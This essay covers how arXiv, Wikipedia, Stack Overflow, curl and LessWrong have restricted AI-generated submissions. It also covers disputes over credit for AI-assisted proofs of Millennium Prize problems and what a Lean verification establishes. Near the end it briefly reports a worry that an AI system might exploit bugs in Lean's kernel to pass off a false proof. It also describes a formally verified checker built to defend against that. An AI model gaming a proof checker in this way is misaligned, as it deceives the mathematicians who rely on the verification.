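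Suppose 20 volunteers each give a paper archive two hours a week and spend half an hour on each paper. They can check 80 papers a week. If 60 arrive, 45 of them worth posting, the volunteers keep up. Then AI makes papers easier to write, and submissions triple to 180 a week. The queue grows by 100 papers a week. After eight weeks it holds 800, and a new paper waits ten weeks. If all the extra papers are poor, only a quarter of the queue is worth posting, so the volunteers approve about 20 good papers a week instead of 45.

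People have little reason not to submit poor papers. If volunteers spend half an hour on a generated paper and then reject it, the person who submitted it may have lost only the few minutes it took to generate.

arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has had a similar problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in large numbers of poor papers. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

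The table compares arXiv with four other communities: the English Wikipedia; Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers; curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data; and LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI.

| Community | Earlier rule | Trigger | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | A university email address let newcomers submit; moderators could limit prolific submitters | Submissions doubled in two years | Newcomers need an endorsement; everyone has a monthly limit; some computer science papers need prior peer review; unchecked AI output can bring a one-year ban |
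| Wikipedia | No guideline on AI-written articles until November 2025 | Reports of LLM problems overwhelmed editors | No AI-written article text, with exceptions for copyediting and translation |
| Stack Overflow | No rule on AI text | A flood of ChatGPT answers, many of them wrong | No AI-drafted answers |
| curl | Cash rewards for reporting security flaws | A flood of worthless AI-written reports | No rewards |
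| LessWrong | Writers could use AI as an assistant but not post lightly edited AI text | More posts that looked LLM-written | No AI text from first-time writers; others must label it |

### Bans on AI text

Stack Overflow temporarily banned AI-generated answers within days of ChatGPT's release. *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022) reports that people were flooding the site with the chatbot's answers, which moderators said had "a high rate of being incorrect". The answers were especially hard to check because they looked plausible, so a volunteer had to know the subject well or run the code to find the mistake.

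The moderators called the ban temporary, but it has lasted four years. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) cites an overwhelming consensus among users for the ban. The company lets each of its other question-and-answer sites set its own rule. When the company tried to loosen enforcement in 2023, volunteer moderators went on strike over a new policy that, according to their open letter, *Moderation Strike*, in effect allowed AI-generated content across the network.

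The ban may have kept some newcomers away. *Unraveling the Impact* found signs that fewer people contributed for the first time after the ban took effect. But ChatGPT arrived at almost the same time, and some of those people may have stopped visiting because they could ask the chatbot instead. In an experiment with 440 participants, the study also found that contributors do more to display their knowledge when a site restricts AI content, apparently because polished writing may no longer show that they know the subject.

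Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules in stages. The guideline they adopted in November 2025 barred only the use of LLMs to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. In March 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 to extend the ban to text added to existing articles, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*. A growing number of administrative reports about LLMs had overwhelmed them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The German edition had already adopted a ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds.

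AI text is a particular worry for Wikipedia because its articles must rest on published sources. Its guideline, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), warns that an LLM can change a passage's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. An editor has to compare the passage with the source to find such an error. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, by Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, describes how its staff spot-checked newcomers' work, mainly to make sure that the citations were real, which doesn't establish that they support the text.

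Wikipedia's ban is more lenient than Stack Overflow's toward people who write in a second language. A Wikipedia editor can have an LLM suggest basic copyedits to her own English, or translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if she follows the conditions for each. Stack Overflow's help page rules out anything that an AI tool has written "in part or in whole", so a programmer in Brazil who knows why some code fails but struggles to explain it in English cannot have an LLM draft the explanation.

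A ban also requires moderators to recognise AI text, which both detectors and human readers sometimes get wrong. Wikipedia warns in its guidance that some people naturally write like an LLM, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A newcomer accused of using AI can't point to hundreds of good edits in her defence, as an established editor can.

### Disclosure and rewards

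curl tried disclosure first. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, an arrangement known as a *bug bounty*, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to know which reports came from AI. He added a question about AI use to the submission form. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He then tried banning AI users, who could open a new account the next day, and shaming them in public, which helped a little.

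In January 2026, curl received seven bug reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, and at the end of the month it stopped paying for reports. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

A reward that once worked could stop working when LLMs make reports quicker to write. In an invented example, a baseless report has a 1 in 200 chance of fooling the developers into paying $1,000, so sending it earns $5 on average, or nothing if there is no reward. Nobody would spend a day writing a report for $5, but someone with an LLM might spend two minutes.

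Ending the bounty does not require anyone to detect AI, and strangers can still report flaws. But honest researchers lose the money too, and those without a salary for this work may need it most. Some of them were using AI well. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to corrections. A ban on AI, if people had obeyed it, would have kept curl from receiving those submissions.

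Other open-source projects accept AI help on conditions. In October 2025, Fedora, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, approved a policy that lets contributors use AI as long as they take full responsibility for the result. They must say so if a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from an AI tool. Fedora relies on people to tell the truth, as curl did, but it doesn't pay for contributions, so a stranger has less to gain by sending in rubbish and lying about it.

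LessWrong asks established writers to put AI-written text in a labelled block. In the comments on *New LessWrong editor*, the post that announced this rule, one established author objected that several of their most widely read posts had involved substantial LLM help. They thought readers would take the label to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore", and said they would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than use it. They suggested letting writers choose among labels for different amounts of AI help.

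This author could leave because readers would follow. First-time writers don't have that option, and they face a stricter rule. According to a note on the site's earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, newcomers may not include any AI text output in their submissions.

There is a reasonable case for treating newcomers differently, since moderators have little besides the first post to judge them by. The site compares that post to a job application. The rule is hardest on newcomers with good ideas and poor English, who have to write their first post without the AI help that established writers can use. They also have the most to gain from that help, since readers are more likely to forgive clumsy prose from a writer they already know.

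### Limits on how much anyone can send

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators could already restrict people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris says AI has made it hard to judge how many papers a person could plausibly write, and calls the new limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

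A limit can be enforced without finding out who used AI. It also applies equally to professors and amateurs, and most people will never reach 24 papers a year. But it may not shorten the queue much. If 35,000 people submit one paper each in a month and another 1,000 submit five each, the total is 40,000. A limit of two a month removes 3,000 papers, or 7.5%. If AI then leads a tenth of the 35,000 to write a second paper, the total rises to 40,500, with everyone still within the limit.

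In the first month of the limit, October, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), about 4% more than in September. Submissions might have risen further without the limit, and one month is too short to tell. The total is also an imperfect measure of the limit's success. If the most prolific submitters send the worst papers, as Dietterich's statement suggests, removing a few thousand of their papers could save moderators more time than removing the same number of typical ones.

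In practice, the limit is looser for large teams. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects big collaborations to get around it by taking turns, which a researcher who works alone cannot do. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers also count towards the limit. This probably matters more to newcomers, who are still learning what arXiv accepts.

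Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv has tied how much science it publishes to how much time its volunteers have. A researcher with AI agents running analyses overnight may now get from a question to a result in days, and she considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. If she is right, a fixed limit will hold back more good work as research gets faster. But removing the limit would not give the volunteers more time, so good papers would wait in the queue behind bad ones.

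### Someone to vouch for you

arXiv also makes newcomers find someone to vouch for them. Until January 2026, a first-time author usually needed only an email address from a university or research institution. Now an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse them. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, called this an attempt to reduce a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

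Endorsers should know the author or look at the paper, and confirm that it belongs in the field, but they do not have to check that it is correct. This moves a small part of the work from volunteer moderators to thousands of other researchers. In Hardwig's terms, the moderators rely on one expert's word about another person, which takes much less work than examining that person's evidence.

The rule formally treats doctoral students and independent researchers the same, since neither can now get in with an email address. But a student can ask her supervisor for an endorsement, while an independent researcher may have to write to strangers, who risk their own standing if they endorse someone they know nothing about. In an *Open Letter* (2026), one such researcher describes asking arXiv for accommodation because of a disability and proposing a provisional route in which staff would review papers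 by people without an endorser. By the researcher's account, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The proposal would have given more work to the staff and moderators whom the rule was supposed to protect, but it is hard to see how else someone without contacts could get their work considered.

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). According to 404 Media, arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules and said that LLMs had made papers without new results especially quick to write. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) had found that computer science review articles were multiplying faster than researchers could keep up with them.

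The rule covers only a small part of the problem, though. Using the detector Pangram, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimated that AI had written 21.4% of computer science reviews and position papers and 14.0% of other papers, which are far more numerous. If 1,000 reviews and 9,000 other papers arrived, AI would have written about 214 of the reviews and 1,260 of the others. Rejecting every review would remove only about one in seven of the AI-written papers, along with about 786 reviews that people wrote.

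People turned away from arXiv can still publish elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to post their papers there. Someone without a university affiliation can use an open archive such as Zenodo, which hosts the *Open Letter*. Authors who do so lose arXiv's readers and whatever confidence those readers have in papers its moderators have accepted.

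### Software that looks for trouble

arXiv screens papers with software too. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that get through. Since May 2026, authors have faced a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM wrote. Dietterich's examples, reported by 404 Media, include made-up references and a leftover note from the LLM telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. He argued that if authors missed something like that, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

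This is the easiest of arXiv's rules for an outsider to follow. It leaves people free to use AI, and anyone can comply by reading the paper and looking up the references, which doesn't require contacts or fluent English. It also targets carelessness directly. But the sanction is severe, and its effects last longer than a year. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors will have to submit peer-reviewed work when they return, typically three papers, before the restriction ends.

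In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared citing invented references to speeding and said it should not bring "the death penalty". He agreed that people should think less of authors who do it, but thought such a mistake did not make someone a failed or deceptive scholar. Other academics attacked him fiercely for this view. A year's ban would not end most careers, but it would do more damage to a student about to look for a job than to a tenured professor.

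Belonging to a large team also helps. arXiv usually holds all of a paper's authors responsible, but if a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv will let the collaboration find and punish the member who submitted it, though it may also suspend that person. It would be absurd to suspend thousands of physicists for one person's carelessness. But three co-authors who trusted a fourth to check the references can all be banned, even though they may have known no more about the problem than the physicists did.

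Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Software reduces the work only if it is reliable enough that nobody has to check its results. The number of papers arXiv holds for closer review has risen even faster than the number it rejects, and Sigurðsson said these cases put a major strain on staff and volunteers. New tools take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

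### When AI lets people in

AI has also made it easier for some people to contribute. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among researchers who began using LLMs, output grew most for those in Asia, many of whom write in a second language. If communities treat every increase in submissions as an increase in poor work, they will miss good work from people previously kept out by the difficulty of writing in English.

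arXiv has relied on this benefit to justify a new demand. It used to accept papers in other languages if they had an English abstract. Since February 2026 it has required a full English version, which can be an AI translation, as Slator reports. Feder, writing in *Physics Today*, says that free translation software clinched the decision, though some researchers hated the idea. The rule saves moderators from having to find someone who reads Portuguese or Japanese, and it gives the authors more readers.

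arXiv holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. This creates a risk for authors who read little English that native speakers don't have, because they cannot easily tell whether a translation has reversed one of their claims. They can ask a bilingual colleague to check the translation, if they have one.

Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, has tried a different way of accepting AI's help. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experimental tool that drafts answers with AI but keeps them hidden until members have "verified, edited and curated" them. Only sites whose moderators agree take part, and they can restrict the tool to certain questions, such as old, unanswered ones. The volunteers can therefore choose how many AI answers to check. In the archive example, they would take 80 papers a week from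 a pile of any size, and no good paper would have to wait behind that pile.

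## Who gets the credit when an AI system solves a problem?

When a Stack Exchange member checks and edits an answer that AI drafted, it isn't obvious whose answer it is. The major academic publishers that Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed have settled part of this question by refusing to list AI systems as authors, usually because authors must take responsibility for their work. Authors may have to withdraw a paper or answer an accusation of fraud, and nobody can hold an AI system to account for either.

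This rule leaves open who should get credit for the AI's work. At least three parties have a claim: the person who used the system, the company that built it, and the earlier researchers whose ideas it drew on. By default, most of the credit goes to the user, whose name is on the paper. Microscope makers aren't listed as authors either, but unlike a microscope, an AI system can come up with the paper's argument.

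In a hypothetical example, a proof needs a method published by earlier researchers, a user who sees where to apply it, and a developer's model that can carry out the hard steps. The proof fails if any of these is missing, so each party could claim all the credit. Game theorists often divide a joint gain by the *Shapley value*, the average amount each party adds across all the orders in which they could join. Here the last to join completes the proof, and each party is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. But if a rival developer's model could also have done the job, the two developers together get a sixth, and the user and the earlier researchers get five-twelfths each. A developer's share therefore depends partly on whether its competitors could have done the job, which outsiders rarely know.

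In autumn 2026, AI systems solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In both cases the user and the developer were hard to separate, because OpenAI ran its own model on the first problem and an Anthropic employee used his company's model on the second.

### The ideas behind the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a *singularity*, meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. A and B say that flows stay smooth, while C and D say that they can break down. C and D both allow a smooth outside force to act on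 the fluid.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the successful approach to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most others in the field simulated promising flows on computers and then proved that the simulation errors did not matter. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead worked without computers, building an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combining them into a cascade that has a singularity.

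By 2023 they had shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), can break down under an outside force. The force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not. Anyone who could show that the Navier–Stokes equations break down under a smooth force would solve the prize problem.

### From a rumour to a proof

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Alpöge also used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the two worked privately for about a year with Claude, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and other models, without official backing from either employer. By Buckmaster's account, they proved on 15 August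 that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and verified the proof in Lean a week later. He called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began rewriting it so that other mathematicians could follow it.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems. The model ran as many agents at once. They could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and message one another. Separate groups of agents tried different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

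OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 found a singularity under a smooth force. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026).

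Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing that news of his progress had reached the company. OpenAI asked for details and offered him computing resources. He spoke with its researchers on 6 September, and the two sides disagree about those conversations.

Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge's credit for his own work. He says the discussion was about OpenAI's separate proof, and that Alpöge's job at a competitor complicated making him an author of it. According to The Pioneer, Bubeck has since apologised for how he worded the career remark, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the team's conduct as honest and generous.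 OpenAI says it contacted the two mathematicians because the rumour led it to believe that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered to release the results together and recognise that theirs came first.

Shortly before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster announced the Euler result and two related ones. He and Alpöge had released them earlier than planned because word had leaked to OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later. It acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force, claimed priority for Navier–Stokes, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. A few hours after his statement, Buckmaster wrote that what the new models could do was "a far bigger story", as Scientific American reported, and that he hoped the labs would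 "set the petty posturing aside".

### Did the model learn from their drafts?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put drafts and arguments into Codex throughout their project. Buckmaster asked whether this material could have influenced OpenAI's model, but did not accuse the company of using it. The drafts could have influenced the model if OpenAI's staff or agents had looked them up, or if the company had trained the model on them.

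OpenAI denies that anyone looked them up. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," Bubeck told reporters, according to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026). The company's announcement said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an investigation had found that the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system.

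Those two months include the August breakthrough but not most of the year the two mathematicians had been working together. The Pioneer also points out that OpenAI has not published the materials behind the investigation or its agents' full logs, so outsiders partly have to take its word. The terms that applied to the drafts are also unclear. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Buckmaster has said he paid OpenAI from his research funds, but that does not establish which terms covered him.

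The proofs do not settle the question either. The Euler results clearly differ, since OpenAI solved the problem without a force and Buckmaster and Alpöge solved it with one. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", but Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Buckmaster, quoted in Live Science, called the word "forced" "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else working that way.

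This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Versions C and D of the official problem both allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to both. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which very likely included the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They could have reached a similar method without seeing anything private.

Nobody disputes that the rumour influenced OpenAI. News that someone has solved a famous problem is useful even if it contains no mathematics, because it suggests that the problem is within reach and worth spending millions of dollars on. The rumour prompted OpenAI to try every open Millennium problem, and the company says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its own success with Euler. So Buckmaster and Alpöge may have affected the timing of OpenAI's solution without contributing to its mathematics.

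The Pioneer reported that, as of 12 September, no independent inquiry cited by either side had publicly resolved the disagreement. By then the disagreement had spread well beyond the people involved. OpenAI had withdrawn its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticised the company. In addition, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a declaration about the effects of competition between AI companies.

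### Claude's share in the Riemann proof

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Alpöge had used an unreleased version of Claude. By his own account, Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result. His collaboration with Buckmaster had been private, but for this proof his employer supplied a model that other mathematicians could not use and had some say over when the result was announced.

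Alpöge said his part was finding the direction. He had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a comparable situation for the real problem. Then Claude far outpaced him. The proof builds on a method that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem. That method relies on something called multiplicity, which is hard to reproduce with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of transformations, and Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

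He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics. His timeline of the discovery came from Claude, which had searched for the relevant steps, and he warned that he was paraphrasing parts he did not fully understand. The published record of who did what therefore depends on his own account, which Claude helped him produce.

Alpöge credits Claude generously, and his account is more believable because it leaves him with less credit as a mathematician. But it also advertises his employer's product. The full record of his conversations with Claude would be better evidence of who contributed what, as would OpenAI's agent logs. Few human collaborations leave records as complete.

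Rubinstein (2026) names the proof after both Alpöge and Claude in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute refers to Alpöge's announcement that "a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had been found", without saying who found it.

There may also be a rival proof written by people. *The AI Era of Mathematics* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a blog post presenting a 940-page work. The Clay Institute's update, however, mentions only the proof Alpöge announced. If the 940-page work is a separate proof, the people who wrote it must have started long before 20 November, and it would seem harsh to deny them credit because they finished a few hours late. Experts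 might also need months or years to check 940 pages by close reading, whereas Rubinstein had finished his machine checks of the Lean proof by the day after the announcement.

### Four grounds for credit

Credit is easiest to assign by *priority*. OpenAI was first to prove the Navier–Stokes result, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. Each side accepts a version of this, or at least has not publicly claimed the other's result. But rewarding priority made more sense when finishing first usually required starting early. After verifying their Euler proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge spent a little over two weeks trying to make it readable. OpenAI started during that time and solved the bigger Navier–Stokes problem in four days.

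If only priority counts, a mathematician with a breakthrough should tell nobody and publish the Lean file at once, however unreadable it is. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only in Lean, but his stated reason was that a written version would have been an unreadable mass of AI text. The Pioneer suggests that researchers may also become less willing to share early ideas or use a company's tools if they fear the company will overtake them.

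*Effort* is a poor guide to who deserves credit. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, as much as 440 people working full-time for a year. The real total must be lower, because OpenAI added agents along the way. But agents don't get tired or give up other work, so nobody needs to reward their hours as a sacrifice. OpenAI spent a lot of money, but research funders do too, and that doesn't make them authors. The proof would be just as important if a later model found it in an hour for $100.

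Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by contrast, spent years on an approach that few others were using. They deserve credit for that mainly because the approach worked. If it had failed, other researchers would have sympathized with them but rarely cited their work.

Their best claim to credit is for the ideas. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's work and that of Buckmaster and Alpöge both relied heavily on theirs. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told the magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves". The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions neither of them, though mathematicians normally credit earlier work in the paper rather than the press release.

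Credit for ideas could also encourage the work that mathematicians will most need people to do. If AI can complete a promising approach in days, finding the approach may be the scarce contribution. People would have little reason to spend years on an approach and publish it unfinished if all the credit went to whoever could afford the most agents to complete it.

It can be hard to find out whose ideas an AI system has used. An LLM can reproduce something from a paper without citing it, and the user may not recognise the source. Scientific American reports that AI tends to copy mathematicians' results and present them as its own. It also reports that the mathematician Maynard praised an AI company's blog post about an earlier result for "giving due credit to various previous works". Howlett notes that the origins of AI's mathematical ideas are famously difficult to trace. In the Navier–Stokes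 case, tracing them was relatively easy because so few people had used the approach. The Riemann proof draws on a much wider range of mathematics, and Alpöge apologised in advance to anyone he had forgotten to thank.

If Alpöge's account is right, some of the ideas came from Claude, and giving him all the credit would overstate what he can do without it. A university that hired him to find such ideas on his own might be disappointed, but one that wanted someone to direct an AI system towards a famous problem would have excellent evidence that he can. If anyone gets credit for Claude's ideas, it would have to be Anthropic. Crediting Anthropic would show other researchers which model to use, but the company has little need for authorship as a reward because it can sell the model.

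Publishers exclude AI from authorship because it cannot take responsibility for a paper, but this rule can give credit to people who discovered nothing. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI proposed, among other options, that he alone write the paper presenting the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that an internal model had found it. He declined. If he had accepted, studied the proof and vouched for it, he could have been the only author under the publishers' rule, even though he first saw the proof after OpenAI had finished it.

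Alpöge is in almost the opposite position. He took part in the discovery but says he has not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Mirończuk would require him to be able to defend the claims in his own contribution, and he may not be able to where he relied on Claude. Lean still lets him and others vouch for the proof's correctness. Rubinstein has taken on some of an author's responsibility without claiming the discovery. He compiled all 175,187 files, found no errors with two independent checking programs, and explained why the theorems in the files actually state the Riemann hypothesis. He is also writing a guide to the proof, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini.

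It makes sense to require that whoever signs a paper takes responsibility for it, because readers need someone to answer their questions, but responsibility is a poor guide to who solved the problem. Journals could record credit separately by asking authors to describe what they contributed, what the AI contributed and whose earlier ideas the proof needed, as many journals already do for human co-authors. Hiring and prize committees could then decide for themselves how much each contribution is worth.

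### Who could win the prizes

The Clay Institute must decide who gets credit for solving its prize problems, and it has some freedom in doing so. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, pointed out that under the prize rules the institute must consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. The institute can name the earlier researchers in the prize citation or recommend including them in the award. theHigherGeometer imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute can't give it to an AI.

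A similar question came up with the only Millennium Prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman, who completed a programme begun by Richard Hamilton, turned down the money, partly because he thought Hamilton deserved as much credit as he did. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a claim comparable to Hamilton's, but in their case there is no human solver who could be awarded the prize instead.

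The Clay Mathematics Institute has not changed its rules. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in early December that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", that discussions were continuing and that the institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann hypothesis. In its update of 4 December, the institute said that the principles behind the rules remain valid, including that a solution should win broad acceptance because people understand it. Its earlier *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the process "deliberately unhurried".

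According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a committee considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a refereed journal or somewhere similar, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have broadly accepted it. Neither proof can win before late 2028. The institute does not take submissions directly, so OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize may not stop a committee from considering its proof.

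The publishers' rule could have more effect, because a person has to sign each proof and answer for it before a journal can publish it. For the Riemann hypothesis, that person could be Alpöge, who says he plans to write the argument up properly. But he expects others to find much shorter versions soon. If someone else publishes the first proof that experts can follow, the committee would have to decide whether the discovery belongs to that author, or whether Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean were the prior insight on which it crucially depended.

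## Does a correct result that no expert understands count as expert knowledge?

Mathematicians learned from the Riemann proof that the most famous conjecture in their field was true, but none of them could explain why. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean came with only a four-page note. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that just reading the code would take one person more than 13 years of full-time work.

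Nobody had to read the proof to find out whether it was correct. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the developers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof and declared "full confidence" in it.

Mathematicians had more reason to doubt a proof in ordinary prose, even though they could read it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, and Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

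Mathematicians used to get much of their authority from being the only people who could tell a good proof from a bad one. Computers can now do that for any proof written in Lean, so what else people expect from mathematicians matters more.

### What a Lean check establishes

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Mathlib's version takes two lines of code: if zeta(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

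In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks each step from the axioms to the statement being proved, in the same way regardless of who wrote the proof. Such proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI agents produced a much longer formal proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days.

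Eight days before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean mean what mathematicians think it means?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Could the proof be exploiting a bug in the kernel?

To illustrate the first question, Buzzard wrote a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove this statement, but somebody could make a subtler mistake and prove a true theorem that is not the one they wanted.

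The Riemann proof passed on all four counts. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that every file compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The verdicts came from the checking programs rather than from Claude Code, which Sutherland used to run them and which might seem too close to the proof's origins. Dozens of other people also compiled the code.

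The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and similar programs, because AI had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has never seen one try without being told to. He had just finished a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. With a large enough computer, anyone can run it on the Riemann proof in under four minutes.

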